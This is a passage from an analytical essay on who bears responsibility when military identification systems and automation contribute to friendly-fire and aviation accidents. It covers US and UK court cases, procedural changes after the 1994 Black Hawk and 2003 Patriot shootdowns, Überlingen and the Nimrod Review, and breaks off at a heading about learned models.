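- War has countless innocent victims, so it makes little sense to compensate only those whom American negligence harmed.
- Few Americans would want to punish service members for mistakes they made while defending their own lives.

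The first and third reasons apply well to a crew under attack, but less well to engineers who had years to design the system. The second is weaker than it looks, because the government did single out these victims. A concurring judge noted that it had paid the passengers' estates while pointedly not acknowledging any wrongdoing. The relatives could not get a ruling on whether anyone had been at fault.

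### Claims against the manufacturer

Companies do not share the government's immunity, so a family that cannot sue the Navy may still be able to sue its supplier. The main limit on such claims comes from a lawsuit over a 1983 training accident, in which a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, over an escape hatch that opened outwards and so would not open against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the verdict.

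The father also claimed that Sikorsky had badly repaired part of the automatic flight control system. That claim failed because he could not show that the company's work, rather than the Navy's, had caused the malfunction. When two organizations have worked on the same device, a family has to prove which of them caused the fault, and those organizations may hold the best evidence.

The hatch claim went to the U.S. Supreme Court, which decided *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) by five votes to four. The majority held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

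1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The first two conditions are meant to ensure that an official, and not only the company, considered the feature in dispute. The government is already immune when its officials use their discretion, for example to trade safety against combat effectiveness. The majority thought suing the supplier over the same choice would undermine that immunity, because suppliers would raise prices to cover the risk. A company that reported a danger might lose the contract, so the warning condition removes the incentive to keep quiet.

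The defence does not cover design features that the government did not choose. If an official orders a standard helicopter by model number, the supplier can still be liable for the way its hatch opens. The same is true if the government specifies how much an air conditioner must cool but not how to build it.

Justice William Brennan objected that approval might be no more than a "rubber stamp" by an official who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. He also pointed out that the defence covers even an obvious and easily corrected defect, as long as the contractor missed it too. The most serious weakness of the warning condition is that it covers only dangers the supplier knows about, not those it should have found, so a company that never looks for dangers has nothing to report.

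The Ninth Circuit combined *Boyle* with the combatant-activities exception to dismiss the claims against the makers of Aegis. It reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people the military directs force at in combat. Aegis was meant to protect American sailors, not "enemy forces or persons associated with those forces". That description hardly fits the passengers of an airliner and does not fit the victims of friendly fire.

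### A missile that hit the wrong vehicle

A trial judge nevertheless applied the same reasoning to friendly fire. In January 1991, near the Kuwaiti border, a Maverick missile from a US Air Force A-10 hit a Marine Corps armoured vehicle. According to a U.S. Marine Corps history, a Marine controller on the ground was directing the aircraft. The history gives the death toll as seven, and the court gave it as six. The families sued the manufacturer, Hughes Aircraft. Because *Boyle* covers design defects, they alleged a manufacturing defect, meaning that this particular missile had left the factory faulty.

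The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993) on several grounds. The judge held that a trial about how Hughes had built the missile would inevitably reveal its secret design. He thought fear of lawsuits might make manufacturers too cautious when troops needed weapons quickly, and that soldiers would have to testify against each other. He also ruled that soldiers' claims raised political questions that courts could not decide, although the Ninth Circuit had been willing to consider the claims of Iranian civilians.

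Some of this reasoning is weak. The judge conceded in a footnote that, as far as anyone knew, all the hardware used in the Gulf War dated from peacetime, so urgency could not explain a badly made missile. The families also had the better argument about duty, which was that the Aegis ruling covered only enemies and that a manufacturer owes American troops weapons that work properly. The judge replied that soldiers necessarily assume the risk of death, but soldiers who accept the risk of enemy fire do not thereby accept the risk of a faulty missile from their own side.

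His reasoning about proof was stronger. The families had no evidence of a defect and planned to prove one by ruling out other causes, such as pilot error. To do that, they needed information about the pilots' orders and the missile's vulnerabilities, which the government had declared secret.

### The Patriot case

The lawsuit over the Patriot missile that killed Navy pilot Nathan White in April 2003 ended solely because of secrecy. His widow, Akiko White, sued Raytheon, claiming that the company had known that Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft. The judge at first let the case go ahead, and both sides began gathering evidence. Then the Secretary of the Army claimed the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. His claim covered Patriot's IFF and classification software and the battery's orders and rules of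 engagement.

Raytheon argued that the Army had known about Patriot's limits in identifying targets and had accepted them. It also listed failures by the military, citing a letter from the Navy's regional commander for several of them:

- The tactical director apparently did not call up the detailed data on the target.
- Nobody recognized that the target was taking evasive action, or ordered the missiles to destroy themselves.
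- An AWACS was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly, but the military had not connected Patriot to it.
- The Army had deployed the batteries in an untried configuration.

Raytheon had an obvious interest in blaming the Army, and the people who might have stopped the missiles had less than ten seconds. But the AWACS track is important because another crew had the correct information but no link to the battery. According to the court papers, the Army also concluded that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery, which gives some support to Hawley's account of a false track.

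The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts dismissed *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008). The judge accepted that Akiko White could make out a case from public information, but he felt he had to dismiss it because he saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing secrets.

Raytheon blamed the Army, which Akiko White could not sue because of the *Feres* rule. The Army's claim of secrecy then ended her case against Raytheon. Someone may well have been at fault, but no court could decide who, which left a gap in public accountability.

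### A narrower defence since April 2026

The law has since moved somewhat in favour of injured soldiers. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. The Army's investigation concluded that Fluor was primarily responsible because it had not supervised him as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the explosion, sued Fluor. Lower courts dismissed the case under a rule that barred nearly all such claims against contractors working with the military in combat.

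The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The majority held that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue. The combatant-activities exception does not itself apply to contractors, and any similar protection would cover only conduct that is the military's own. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, which could not be a party to the case, and that a jury would have to judge wartime policy.

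The *Hencely* majority did not mention the Aegis or Maverick rulings. The case concerned services rather than weapons, so its effect on claims over equipment is uncertain. The table shows how the law would likely apply if an identification system's failure led to the death of an American service member.

| Alleged failure | Likely position after *Hencely* |
|---|---|
| A design that the government approved in detail | *Boyle* protects the supplier |
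| A danger in that design that the supplier knew about and hid from the government | *Boyle* does not protect the supplier |
| A feature that the specifications left open | *Boyle* probably does not protect the supplier |
| Equipment that did not match its specifications | *Boyle* does not apply; the broad rule from the Maverick case is now doubtful |
| Bad orders, settings or training by the military | *Feres* bars a claim against the government |

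The state secrets privilege could still end any of the claims against a supplier. For software, much would depend on how the government wrote its requirements. A contract that sets out the rules for labelling a track as a missile resembles the escape hatch drawing, while one that only asks for a certain accuracy is more like the air conditioner order. A claimant would therefore have to establish who chose Patriot's classification criteria and how closely the Army had reviewed them.

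The military's investigation also affects a family's chances in court. Hencely could rely on an Army report that blamed the contractor. If a report instead finds that the equipment met its specifications and the crew made a mistake, that finding supports the supplier's defence, while *Feres* protects the Army from being sued.

### The British approach

British courts recognize combat immunity. New Law Journal's *Armed forces* (2013) summarizes it as covering all active operations in which troops are exposed to attack, including the planning and preparation. Commanders have no duty to maintain a safe system of work in battle.

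The leading case arose from a friendly-fire incident near Basra just after midnight on 25 March 2003. The commander of a British Challenger tank saw hot spots through his thermal sight and took them for men at a bunker. The hot spots were soldiers on top of another Challenger, from a battle group he did not know was there. He had lost his bearings and thought he was firing in a different direction. He described the position wrongly to a sergeant, who could not find the hot spots himself but later gave permission to fire. The second shell killed Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke. Two other soldiers suffered serious injuries.

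Allbutt's widow and the two survivors sued the Ministry of Defence. They said the ministry should have fitted the tanks with devices that automatically distinguish friend from foe, and with equipment that shows a crew where they are and which way they are looking. They also said the soldiers' training in recognizing vehicles was inadequate. The ministry asked the courts to strike out the claims without a trial.

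In *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court allowed soldiers' damages claims over Iraq to go ahead. Solicitors Journal's *Soldiers' Iraq damages claims can go ahead, Supreme Court rules* reports that the judges divided four to three on combat immunity. *MoD told by Supreme Court it does have a 'duty of care'*, by Leigh Day, a law firm in the case, quotes Lord Hope as saying that the tank claims were about training and the "provision of technology and equipment". Officials usually make decisions about training and equipment well before a battle, when they have time to think.

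The ruling allowed the claimants to try to prove that the ministry had been negligent, but did not decide whether it had been. The limits of immunity are also uncertain, since it covers some planning. If a government sends tanks into battle without identification devices because an invasion cannot wait, its decision is partly about equipment and partly about operations. The Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021 later set a six-year limit, which courts cannot extend, on claims for death or injury in operations abroad.

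### Who checks the designer?

The best argument for immunity is that a trial about a defective weapon can easily require a jury to judge decisions that people made under fire, because the manufacturer will blame the crew or their commanders, as Raytheon did. Courts should therefore take care with these claims, but the risk does not justify barring them completely. The majority in *Hencely* pointed out that American courts had held officers liable for wartime seizures of property as early as 1804.

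It is also reasonable to protect a supplier that built what the government ordered, if an official understood the danger and accepted it for a military reason. The case for protection is much weaker if nobody noticed the danger. Patriot's testers did notice the misclassified tracks, but that does not mean anyone in the Army weighed the danger properly.

The argument about prices is partly right. After *Hencely*, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider how they price their contracts. But a higher price can be useful if it reflects a real difference in safety. Suppose that two companies offer the same kind of radar:

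| | Cost of building | Expected claims | Price with immunity | Price with liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier design | $100 million | $10 million | $100 million | $110 million |
| Safer design | $105 million | $1 million | $105 million | $106 million |

If a government buys whichever radar is cheaper, it will choose the safer design over the riskier one only when suppliers are liable. It pays $6 million more than it would if suppliers were immune, but fewer people die. This works only if suppliers compete and can estimate the risk. An army that already depends on one company's missile system may pay more for the same equipment.

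The main objection to immunity is that it leaves the designer without an outside check. The military approves the specifications, tests the equipment, trains the crews and investigates the accident. If it missed a danger earlier, it has a reason not to look hard for it later, because finding it would mean admitting a mistake. A court would let someone with no stake in the original decision ask for the documents.

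The judge in the Maverick case thought the government could control its suppliers by ending their contracts or prosecuting them. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that one supplier, Lucas Aul, had admitted in a plea bargain to falsifying test results for defective missile-launcher parts. However, the company was cleared of causing the Marines' deaths. Prosecution can punish a company for lying to its customer, but it is of little use against an honest design mistake that the customer approved. Ending a contract is a strong threat only if the military can buy from someone else.

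Independent testers can find such mistakes before anyone dies, provided that commanders have to act on the results. Legislatures can demand those results and change the law. The majority in *Hencely* noted that Congress had expressly protected some contractors from lawsuits, including those who carried out atomic weapons tests, and suggested that claims from war zones might be a good subject for legislation. Congress could also let a court examine secret evidence in private, or it could pay families without requiring them to prove fault. Families who were paid would still need an investigator from outside the chain of command to find out why the equipment failed.

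## Which procedural changes worked

Commanders began changing procedures for operations over northern Iraq the day after the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, months before any officer faced charges. The Defense Department and the Air Force eventually took hundreds of corrective actions. GAO listed many of them but did not evaluate them. Their number alone is weak evidence that they worked, because a headquarters can issue an order and collect signatures for it without the units on either side of a handoff learning anything more about each other.

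### A test for each change

A change closes a responsibility gap between two organizations if it gives a named person or post the duty to prevent the error, the information to detect it and the authority to stop it, and if both organizations can see when the arrangement fails. A change that adds only a duty or a signature shifts blame to someone who is easier to identify but no better able to prevent the next accident.

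In the invented accident, an army headquarters never forwarded a new identification code to a battery. A procedure could require the battery to acknowledge each code within an hour, and the air operations centre to route friendly aircraft around any battery that has not done so. Both sides would then notice a missing code the same evening. The centre could act on it without giving the army any orders, because it only needs authority over its own aircraft. If the army instead ordered its duty officer to forward every code and sign a log, the centre would still not know whether the battery had the code.

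The test measures how well a change is designed, not whether people followed it or whether it saved lives. Some changes reduce risk without affecting a handoff. In 1994 the Army painted white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades to make them easier to recognize from the air, which helped any pilot who looked carefully but didn't change anyone's duties.

### The changes of 1994

The task force replaced the Black Hawks' "as required" entry in the air tasking order with their flight times. Fighter pilots could now expect helicopters at particular times, and a missing time would look like a mistake. However, the order could list only the flights that the Army reported early enough. In describing the change, GAO does not say who had to follow up on a late flight plan, or whether a helicopter without an entry had to stay on the ground.

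The task force also required spoken confirmation that every aircraft had passed a Mode 4 check before it entered the zone. Many AWACS crews had not applied the old check to helicopters, but the new one clearly covered all aircraft. Because the result was said aloud, both crews knew it, and if nobody spoke, both could tell that the check had not happened. This is the best designed of the 1994 changes, although it covers only the moment of entry. A transponder can fail later, and the fighter pilots still need someone to tell them which aircraft have passed.

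New radios let the helicopter crews talk to the fighter pilots. A Black Hawk pilot who heard an F-15 pilot describe two helicopters in a valley could have told him who they were. But the radios would protect a helicopter only if its crew used the fighters' frequency and someone was responsible for checking that they did.

The task force made one Air Force colonel the full-time commander of the air component, which settled who was in charge but did not by itself give him the Army's flight plans. It also finally obtained the F-15 pilot whom its commander had wanted on the staff. The air component's assistant director of operations told GAO that this "paid big dividends". He had wanted the post filled, so his praise is weak evidence, but his reason for wanting it is plausible. Disputes about the F-15s had been coming up regularly at commanders' meetings, and the staff had no one who could easily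 talk to the F-15 pilots. A pilot on the staff could explain rules to them, but had no power to enforce those rules.

Commanders also restricted the procedures for attacking Iraqi helicopters. The restriction may have protected the Black Hawks more than anything else, because it could work even if the schedule, the codes and the radios all failed. But it depended on pilots obeying it, and F-15 pilots had already ignored an order to break off an attack.

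The Air Force recertified all its AWACS crews by 13 October 1994. Retraining does not close a gap between organizations, and if Snook is right about practical drift, its effects fade as crews learn new shortcuts. A less prominent change may have lasted longer. The Air Force wanted to limit the time each AWACS crew spent away from home to 120 days a year, and by July 1995 it had reduced the figure from 166 to 135. By August 1996 it had also increased the number of crews from 28 to 40. If 28 crews had each been spending 166 days away, 40 crews could have done the same work in about 116 days each:

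> 28 × 166 ÷ 40 ≈ 116

More crews would mean more time for training together, which the crew of 14 April had lacked.

Higher commands relied more on assurances, which are little more than sign-offs when commanders vouch for their own operations. In July 1994 the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told senior commanders to review their joint task forces and set up regular oversight. Three months later he informed the Secretary of Defense that all of them had done so.

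Outside teams did visit the operation in Iraq, however. A joint Air Force and Army team flew with the F-15, Black Hawk and AWACS units in mid-1994 and made more than 40 recommendations. A second team visited in October 1995 and made another 166. The increase could mean that the operation was getting worse or that the second team looked harder, but both reports are classified. GAO says only that the operation had adopted "a number" of the recommendations.

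### Why a clean record proves little

Fatal accidents are so rare that the lack of a repeat doesn't show these changes worked. Before the shootdown, the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, which seemed to show that its safeguards worked.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to work out how much such a record can establish. Suppose that accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of none in 50,000 hours is e^(−50,000r). The highest rate compatible with the record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

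> e^(−50,000r) = 0.05
>
> r = −ln(0.05) ÷ 50,000 ≈ 3 ÷ 50,000 = 6 per 100,000 hours

The day before the shootdown, the record was compatible with up to 6 major accidents per 100,000 hours. The operation flew about 50 hours a day, so the upper rate would have meant about three accidents every 1,000 days.

A clean record after the changes would have been no more informative. If the true rate had been one accident per 50,000 hours and the changes had made no difference, the chance of another 50,000 hours without an accident would still have been e^(−1), or 37 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen below one per 50,000 hours, the operation would have needed 150,000 accident-free hours, more than eight years at the same pace. It ended in December 1996, less than three years after the shootdown.

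Flying hours may also be the wrong measure. Most of those hours carried little risk of this kind of accident, which required helicopters to be deep in the zone while fighters were sweeping it. If there had been only 50 such flights, all of them safe, the risk on each could still be as high as 6 percent by the rule of three. It is also doubtful that the rate is constant, because the risk rises if people gradually stop following the rules.

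Commanders can learn much faster from failures that do not kill anyone. If 2 percent of transponders are faulty, a spoken check of 500 aircraft will find about ten, perhaps within weeks. Commanders can then see whether crews are making the check and whether the fault rate is rising. When an arrangement hides its failures, commanders have no such figures and see no problem until someone dies.

### Eleven days in 2003

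The Patriot shootdowns are an exception because a second accident tested a new procedure almost immediately. Commanders put the launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, but eleven days later a battery still shot down Nathan White's F/A-18.

The standby order gave the battalion's tactical director the authority to delay a launch, but no better way to tell an aircraft from a missile. Neither he nor the battery crews could see that they understood "ready" differently. Narrowing the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, as the British board later wanted, would not have saved White either, because the computer had reported a ballistic missile.

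Hawley reports that an Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general for not aborting the interceptors after launch, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this judgment hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley seems right, since the director had less than ten seconds to abort, and a reprimand would not have helped the next director recognize a false track.

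Commanders went much further after White's death. The Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved the shot. Trench Art adds that commanders forbade crews to set launchers to fully automatic and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. The IFF advice would help only with batteries that had the Mode 1 codes, which the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked.

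Giving the Air Force controller the decision to fire largely passes the test. One post had the duty to protect friendly aircraft, a wider view of the airspace and the power to prevent a launch. A controller who lost contact with a battery would know, and the battery could not fire in the meantime. But a ballistic missile often arrives before a controller can approve a shot, and Hawley says the change effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries launched nothing more during the invasion, and Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for them to stop. The absence of further friendly fire is therefore no evidence of how well the controllers identified targets.

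In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Air Force still held authority over Patriot launches. The Army had added oversight of firing decisions, included situations like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it had not made the courses much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors continued in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. These tests are better evidence about the new training than the lack of another fatal accident, and they suggest that it only partly worked.

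### The check that the RAF had to recommend again

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado made 12 recommendations. The commander-in-chief of the RAF's Strike Command reviewed the inquiry and added three more. One of these was a "positive challenge and response IFF check" after take-off between every aircraft and a control authority, according to the Ministry of Defence summary of May 2004.

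The task force in northern Iraq had adopted much the same check ten years earlier. British aircraft flew in that operation, and two British officers had died in the Black Hawks, so the RAF would have known about the idea. Most likely, the check did not carry over because it applied only to that operation. A task force's orders lapse when it disbands, and apparently nobody was responsible for adding the check to each air force's permanent procedures.

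The British missile unit that regularly challenged departing aircraft in 2003 had logged no fault in the Tornado. This could mean that the unit received a reply, did not challenge this aircraft or did not record the result. The new check requires a spoken answer, so a missing answer counts as a failure. If the Tornado's transponder was silent for the whole flight, as seems possible, the new check would have revealed the fault while the crew could still turn back.

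The earlier example of 10,000 aircraft shows how much such a check might help. In it, 198 friendly aircraft and 100 enemy ones did not answer a challenge. If a check after take-off found three-quarters of the faulty transponders and kept those aircraft away from the batteries, about 50 silent friendly aircraft would remain. The chance that a silent aircraft was friendly would fall from about two in three to one in three:

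> 50 ÷ (50 + 100) ≈ 33 percent

This is a large improvement, but it still does not justify firing on an aircraft only because it fails to reply. The check also tests only the aircraft's half of the system. It would not have revealed the missing codes in the Patriot battery or the faults in USS Gettysburg's receiver in 2024. To find those problems, the unit that might fire would have to challenge a known friendly aircraft and confirm that it received the reply.

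Strike Command's chief also wanted the Tornado modified to show a cockpit warning whenever the IFF failed. The warning would go to the crew, who already had a duty to follow the procedure for a failed IFF and the authority to change their route. Crews are also less likely to forget a warning light than a rule. The change would work best if the RAF also corrected the instructions on flying without IFF, which the board called misleading.

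The recommendations about organizations were much weaker. They included "closer co-ordination" on the use of airspace and a review of doctrine to improve liaison between the components. They did not specify who had to tell whom where the batteries were, or what would happen if nobody did. The ministry said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

The Americans had a similar difficulty with Mode 4 itself. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing it and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, as saying that one reason nobody had fixed it earlier was that the Pentagon had not treated IFF as important "in the way that the big-ticket, high-visibility programs are". An aircraft programme has a commander and contractors who want it to succeed, but IFF is a small part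 of many programmes.

The eventual solution was Mode 5, but the services adopted its parts at different times. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes an exercise in which some systems could not yet use the newer Link 16 message format for Mode 5 identifications. Testers had to reconstruct the missing data afterwards. In a real battle, one unit could have identified an aircraft correctly but been unable to share the result.

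### What British auditors found

A year before the Tornado was lost, the British National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence* (2002), a report on combat identification, said that the risk of friendly fire was greatest at the "interfaces between the environments", meaning where land, sea and air forces meet. It also found that the ministry had done no wide-ranging analysis of joint and coalition operations. The ministry had approved a policy in July 2001 and assigned a steering group to carry it out, but the policy set no clear timetable or budget. Some people thought the group represented too many interests. Two NATO bodies also had overlapping responsibilities for identification.

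American auditors were making a similar complaint. The subtitle of GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001) called for "strengthened management efforts".

In 2002 the ministry appointed a "senior responsible owner" for combat identification. Five years later, the House of Commons *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* found that this official had no budget and no line management authority. The committee asked the ministry to find out what difference the post had made and whether more authority would help. Without a budget, such an official can report that a programme is late but cannot pay to speed it up. This is the clearest British example of a change that shifted blame, or at least identified who should bear it.

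The committee's other findings were mostly critical:

- The ministry had delayed, deferred or cut back more than half of its equipment programmes for combat identification in four years.
- It had held up one programme, to identify vehicles on the battlefield, for six years while it waited for allies to decide what they would buy.
- It had set up a database of friendly-fire incidents, as the committee had asked in 2002, but the database did not include allies' rates.
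- It had printed 60,000 cards to remind troops about identification and shipped them to Iraq, but supply problems kept them from reaching the front line.

The cards are a small example of a handoff that fails the test, because someone could truthfully report that the ministry had produced them even though the soldiers who needed them had none.

Inquiries were slow as well. The ministry aimed to finish them within 14 weeks, but the four into British friendly-fire deaths in Iraq in 2003 took between eight and 28 months. The Tornado inquiry took 12 months, and crews kept flying in the meantime. According to the Public Accounts Committee, investigators were waiting for a study of the aircraft's IFF and had trouble getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use.

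These audits were less critical of aircraft than of ground forces. The committee acknowledged improvements in air and naval operations but concluded that the ministry had failed to develop "viable" solutions overall, despite recommendations in 1992 and 2002. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence progress in combat identification* reported mixed progress in speeding up the work. It credited the ministry with better data, new training courses and new equipment. In its reply, which DefenceTalk reposted, the ministry emphasized the same progress at sea and in the air and said the ground was a harder environment. These sources do not establish whether RAF crews were making the new check after take-off.

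### Überlingen: which instruction to obey

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people (BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). The accident was civilian, but it also involved a handoff between an organization on the ground, crews in the air and an automated system.

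Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that uses transponder replies to detect nearby traffic. When two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate, commanding one crew to climb and the other to descend. A Swiss controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

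The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had issued to either crew. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, by a pilot who runs a training site, adds that the controller was watching two screens, his telephones were out of order, and some warning equipment had been switched off without his knowledge. The BFU placed much of the responsibility on his employer, Skyguide. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly. The BFU also found that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules on TCAS differently because the rules were ambiguous.

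The BFU made 21 recommendations. According to FlightGlobal, the main one was that pilots must follow a TCAS command regardless of what a controller tells them, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The BFU reasoned that the system works only if both crews obey it. According to Code7700, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the rules for airlines worldwide, now also gives TCAS commands priority over controllers' instructions.

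The rule gives the pilot a clear duty and the authority to disobey the controller, and the command itself tells the pilot what to do. The arrangement is weaker for the controller. The BFU wanted aircraft to send each TCAS command automatically to the controller's screen. Without that link, the controller has to wait for the pilot to report the command by radio and may give a conflicting instruction in the meantime.

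Unlike the military cases, aviation also has a large study of whether people follow the rule. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar recordings covering nine million flight hours in Europe and classified only 38 percent of TCAS commands as followed. In another 58 percent, the crew did not follow the command or flew in the opposite direction. The figures were much better 12 seconds after the command, but crews still failed to fly almost a third of the manoeuvres correctly. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, put the share of crews who manoeuvred in the opposite direction at 34 percent.

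The figures are somewhat uncertain because radar shows what an aircraft did but not why, and estimates from other data put the share of commands not followed as low as about 11 percent. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization behind the study, could not draw statistically significant conclusions about the effect on safety because dangerous cases were too rare. It did find some cases in which the aircraft passed much closer together because a pilot had not responded correctly.

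Even if the true share lies between these estimates, a clear rule is evidently not enough. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) also found aircraft flying every day in busy European airspace with TCAS out of service or set to give warnings without commands. Manufacturers have responded by making the commands easier to follow. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* recommends functions that help prevent unnecessary alerts and let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre.

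Air defence would also benefit from deciding beforehand which of two conflicting instructions takes priority, but crews should not obey their computer as pilots obey TCAS. A mistaken TCAS command usually causes an unnecessary climb or descent, whereas a mistaken firing command can kill a crew. A report that the target is friendly could instead take priority over an order to fire until someone had checked the report. The Navy had no such clear priority in the Red Sea, where calls to stop shooting went unheard or unanswered.

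### Named duty holders after the Nimrod Review

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, examined how the aircraft had come to be considered safe.

The ministry had commissioned a safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft's risks were acceptable. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, analysed the hazards; a team in the ministry managed the work; and QinetiQ, a defence research company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open when it handed over the work and had not made this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ had approved the work without checking it properly. Each organization took reassurance from the previous one's signature, although none of them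 had established that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave criticized ten people by name from the two companies and the ministry.

The ministry then created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, and a chain of duty holders, who are named officers personally answerable for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. They must keep that risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who cannot do this must pass the problem to a more senior one or stop the flying.

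This arrangement passes most of the test. The officer has the duty and, unlike the owner for combat identification, the authority to stop the dangerous activity. The regulator can discover when the arrangement is failing. The arrangement is weaker on information, because a duty holder still depends on engineers and manufacturers to report hazards honestly. It resembles Thompson's proposal to name overseers in advance, except that a duty holder also commands the activity being overseen.

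A British duty holder would have helped with only part of the Tornado's problem. That officer could have grounded aircraft that had not passed an IFF check, or refused to let them return through airspace covered by a battery without codes, but could not have made the US Army load those codes or change its computer's criteria. There is also little evidence about the results of having duty holders, because fatal military accidents are rare in Britain and several other things changed at the same time.

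### Costs and objections

Restrictions meant to prevent friendly fire can make a weapon much less effective. During NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo, British troops could use their Rapier missiles only in self-defence because they might have shot down allied aircraft. Public Finance's *How friendly fire puts weapons out of action* (2002) reports that the ministry put the system's effectiveness at 25 percent of its capability. The restriction was probably justified over Kosovo, where the allies controlled the sky.

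The trade-off is harder to judge for Patriot. Taking away the batteries' firing authority before the invasion of Iraq would probably have saved three airmen. But the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, and a single Scud had killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1991. If the delay had let even one missile reach a crowded camp, more people could have died than the restriction saved. A better rule would give early approval to fire on ballistic missiles but strictly require outside confirmation before firing on anything that might be an aircraft.

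Equipment is expensive too. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence combat identification* put the cost of Britain's new IFF system at £396 million. Brown (2017) reported a further contract to install Mode 5 on British equipment already in service, with separate contracts for new ships and aircraft. According to the reply that DefenceTalk reposted, the auditors noted in 2006 that the ministry had invested some £3.8 billion in projects containing elements of combat identification. That wording suggests the total includes equipment with other uses.

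Spoken checks cost little but take up radio time. If each took ten seconds, 40 fighters would occupy the frequency for almost seven minutes. That is acceptable before a planned patrol but may not be when aircraft take off in a hurry to meet an attack.

A more basic objection is that naming one person creates a scapegoat, which would suit the people who designed a bad arrangement. This is a good reason to reject posts like the senior responsible owner's, but the objection is weaker when the named officer can stop the activity and has the information to know when to do so. Such an officer may become too cautious, since he will suffer for an accident but not for cancelling a mission unnecessarily. A superior therefore needs to review cancellations as well as accidents.

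A coalition can pass the test even though nobody has authority over both allies, because each ally can make its own actions depend on confirmation from the other. An air force can keep its aircraft away from batteries that have not acknowledged the day's codes, and an army can hold its fire in sectors where the air force has not confirmed its routes. Under this arrangement, one ally's poor communications will restrict what the other can do, which may explain why commanders in a hurry prefer a liaison officer.

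### Verdicts

The evidence column rates how well the record supports each verdict.

| Change | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter times in the tasking order, 1994 | Mostly closed the gap, except for flights reported late | Weak; no published measure of results |
| Spoken Mode 4 check before entry, 1994 | Closed the gap at the moment of entry, but did not become a lasting RAF rule | Moderate; the Tornado case shows the need for it |
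| Shared radios, 1994 | Partly closed it; supplied a means of warning but no clear duty | Weak |
| One dedicated air commander, 1994 | Partly closed it; clarified authority without supplying flight plans | Weak |
| F-15 pilot on the staff, 1994 | Partly closed it; improved information without adding authority | Weak; one official's praise |
| AWACS recertification, 1994 | Did not close it; the extra crews probably helped more | Weak on results, though the Air Force recorded completion |
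| Patriot launchers on standby, March 2003 | Failed | Strong; the second fatal shootdown happened under this rule |
| Recommended reprimand for the tactical director | Moved blame | Moderate; relies on Hawley's account |
| Air Force approval for Patriot launches, April 2003 | Closed the gap for friendly aircraft, at a high cost to missile defence | Weak; no launches followed |
| Changes to Patriot training after 2003 | Partly worked | Moderate; similar errors recurred in tests |
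| IFF check after take-off, recommended in 2004 | Would close the gap for faulty transponders, but not for faulty receivers | Moderate on design, weak on use |
| Cockpit warning for IFF failure, recommended in 2004 | Would close the gap for the aircrew | Moderate on design, weak on use |
| Closer liaison between components, recommended in 2004 | Did not close it; named nobody | Moderate; follows from the wording |
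| British owner for combat identification, 2002 | Moved blame | Strong on the lack of authority |
| Priority for TCAS commands after Überlingen | Settled which instruction counts, but many crews still do not comply | Strong on compliance, weak on accidents prevented |
| British duty holders after 2009 | Closed the gap within one country's forces, not between allies | Weak on results |

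## What changes when the automated part is a learned model

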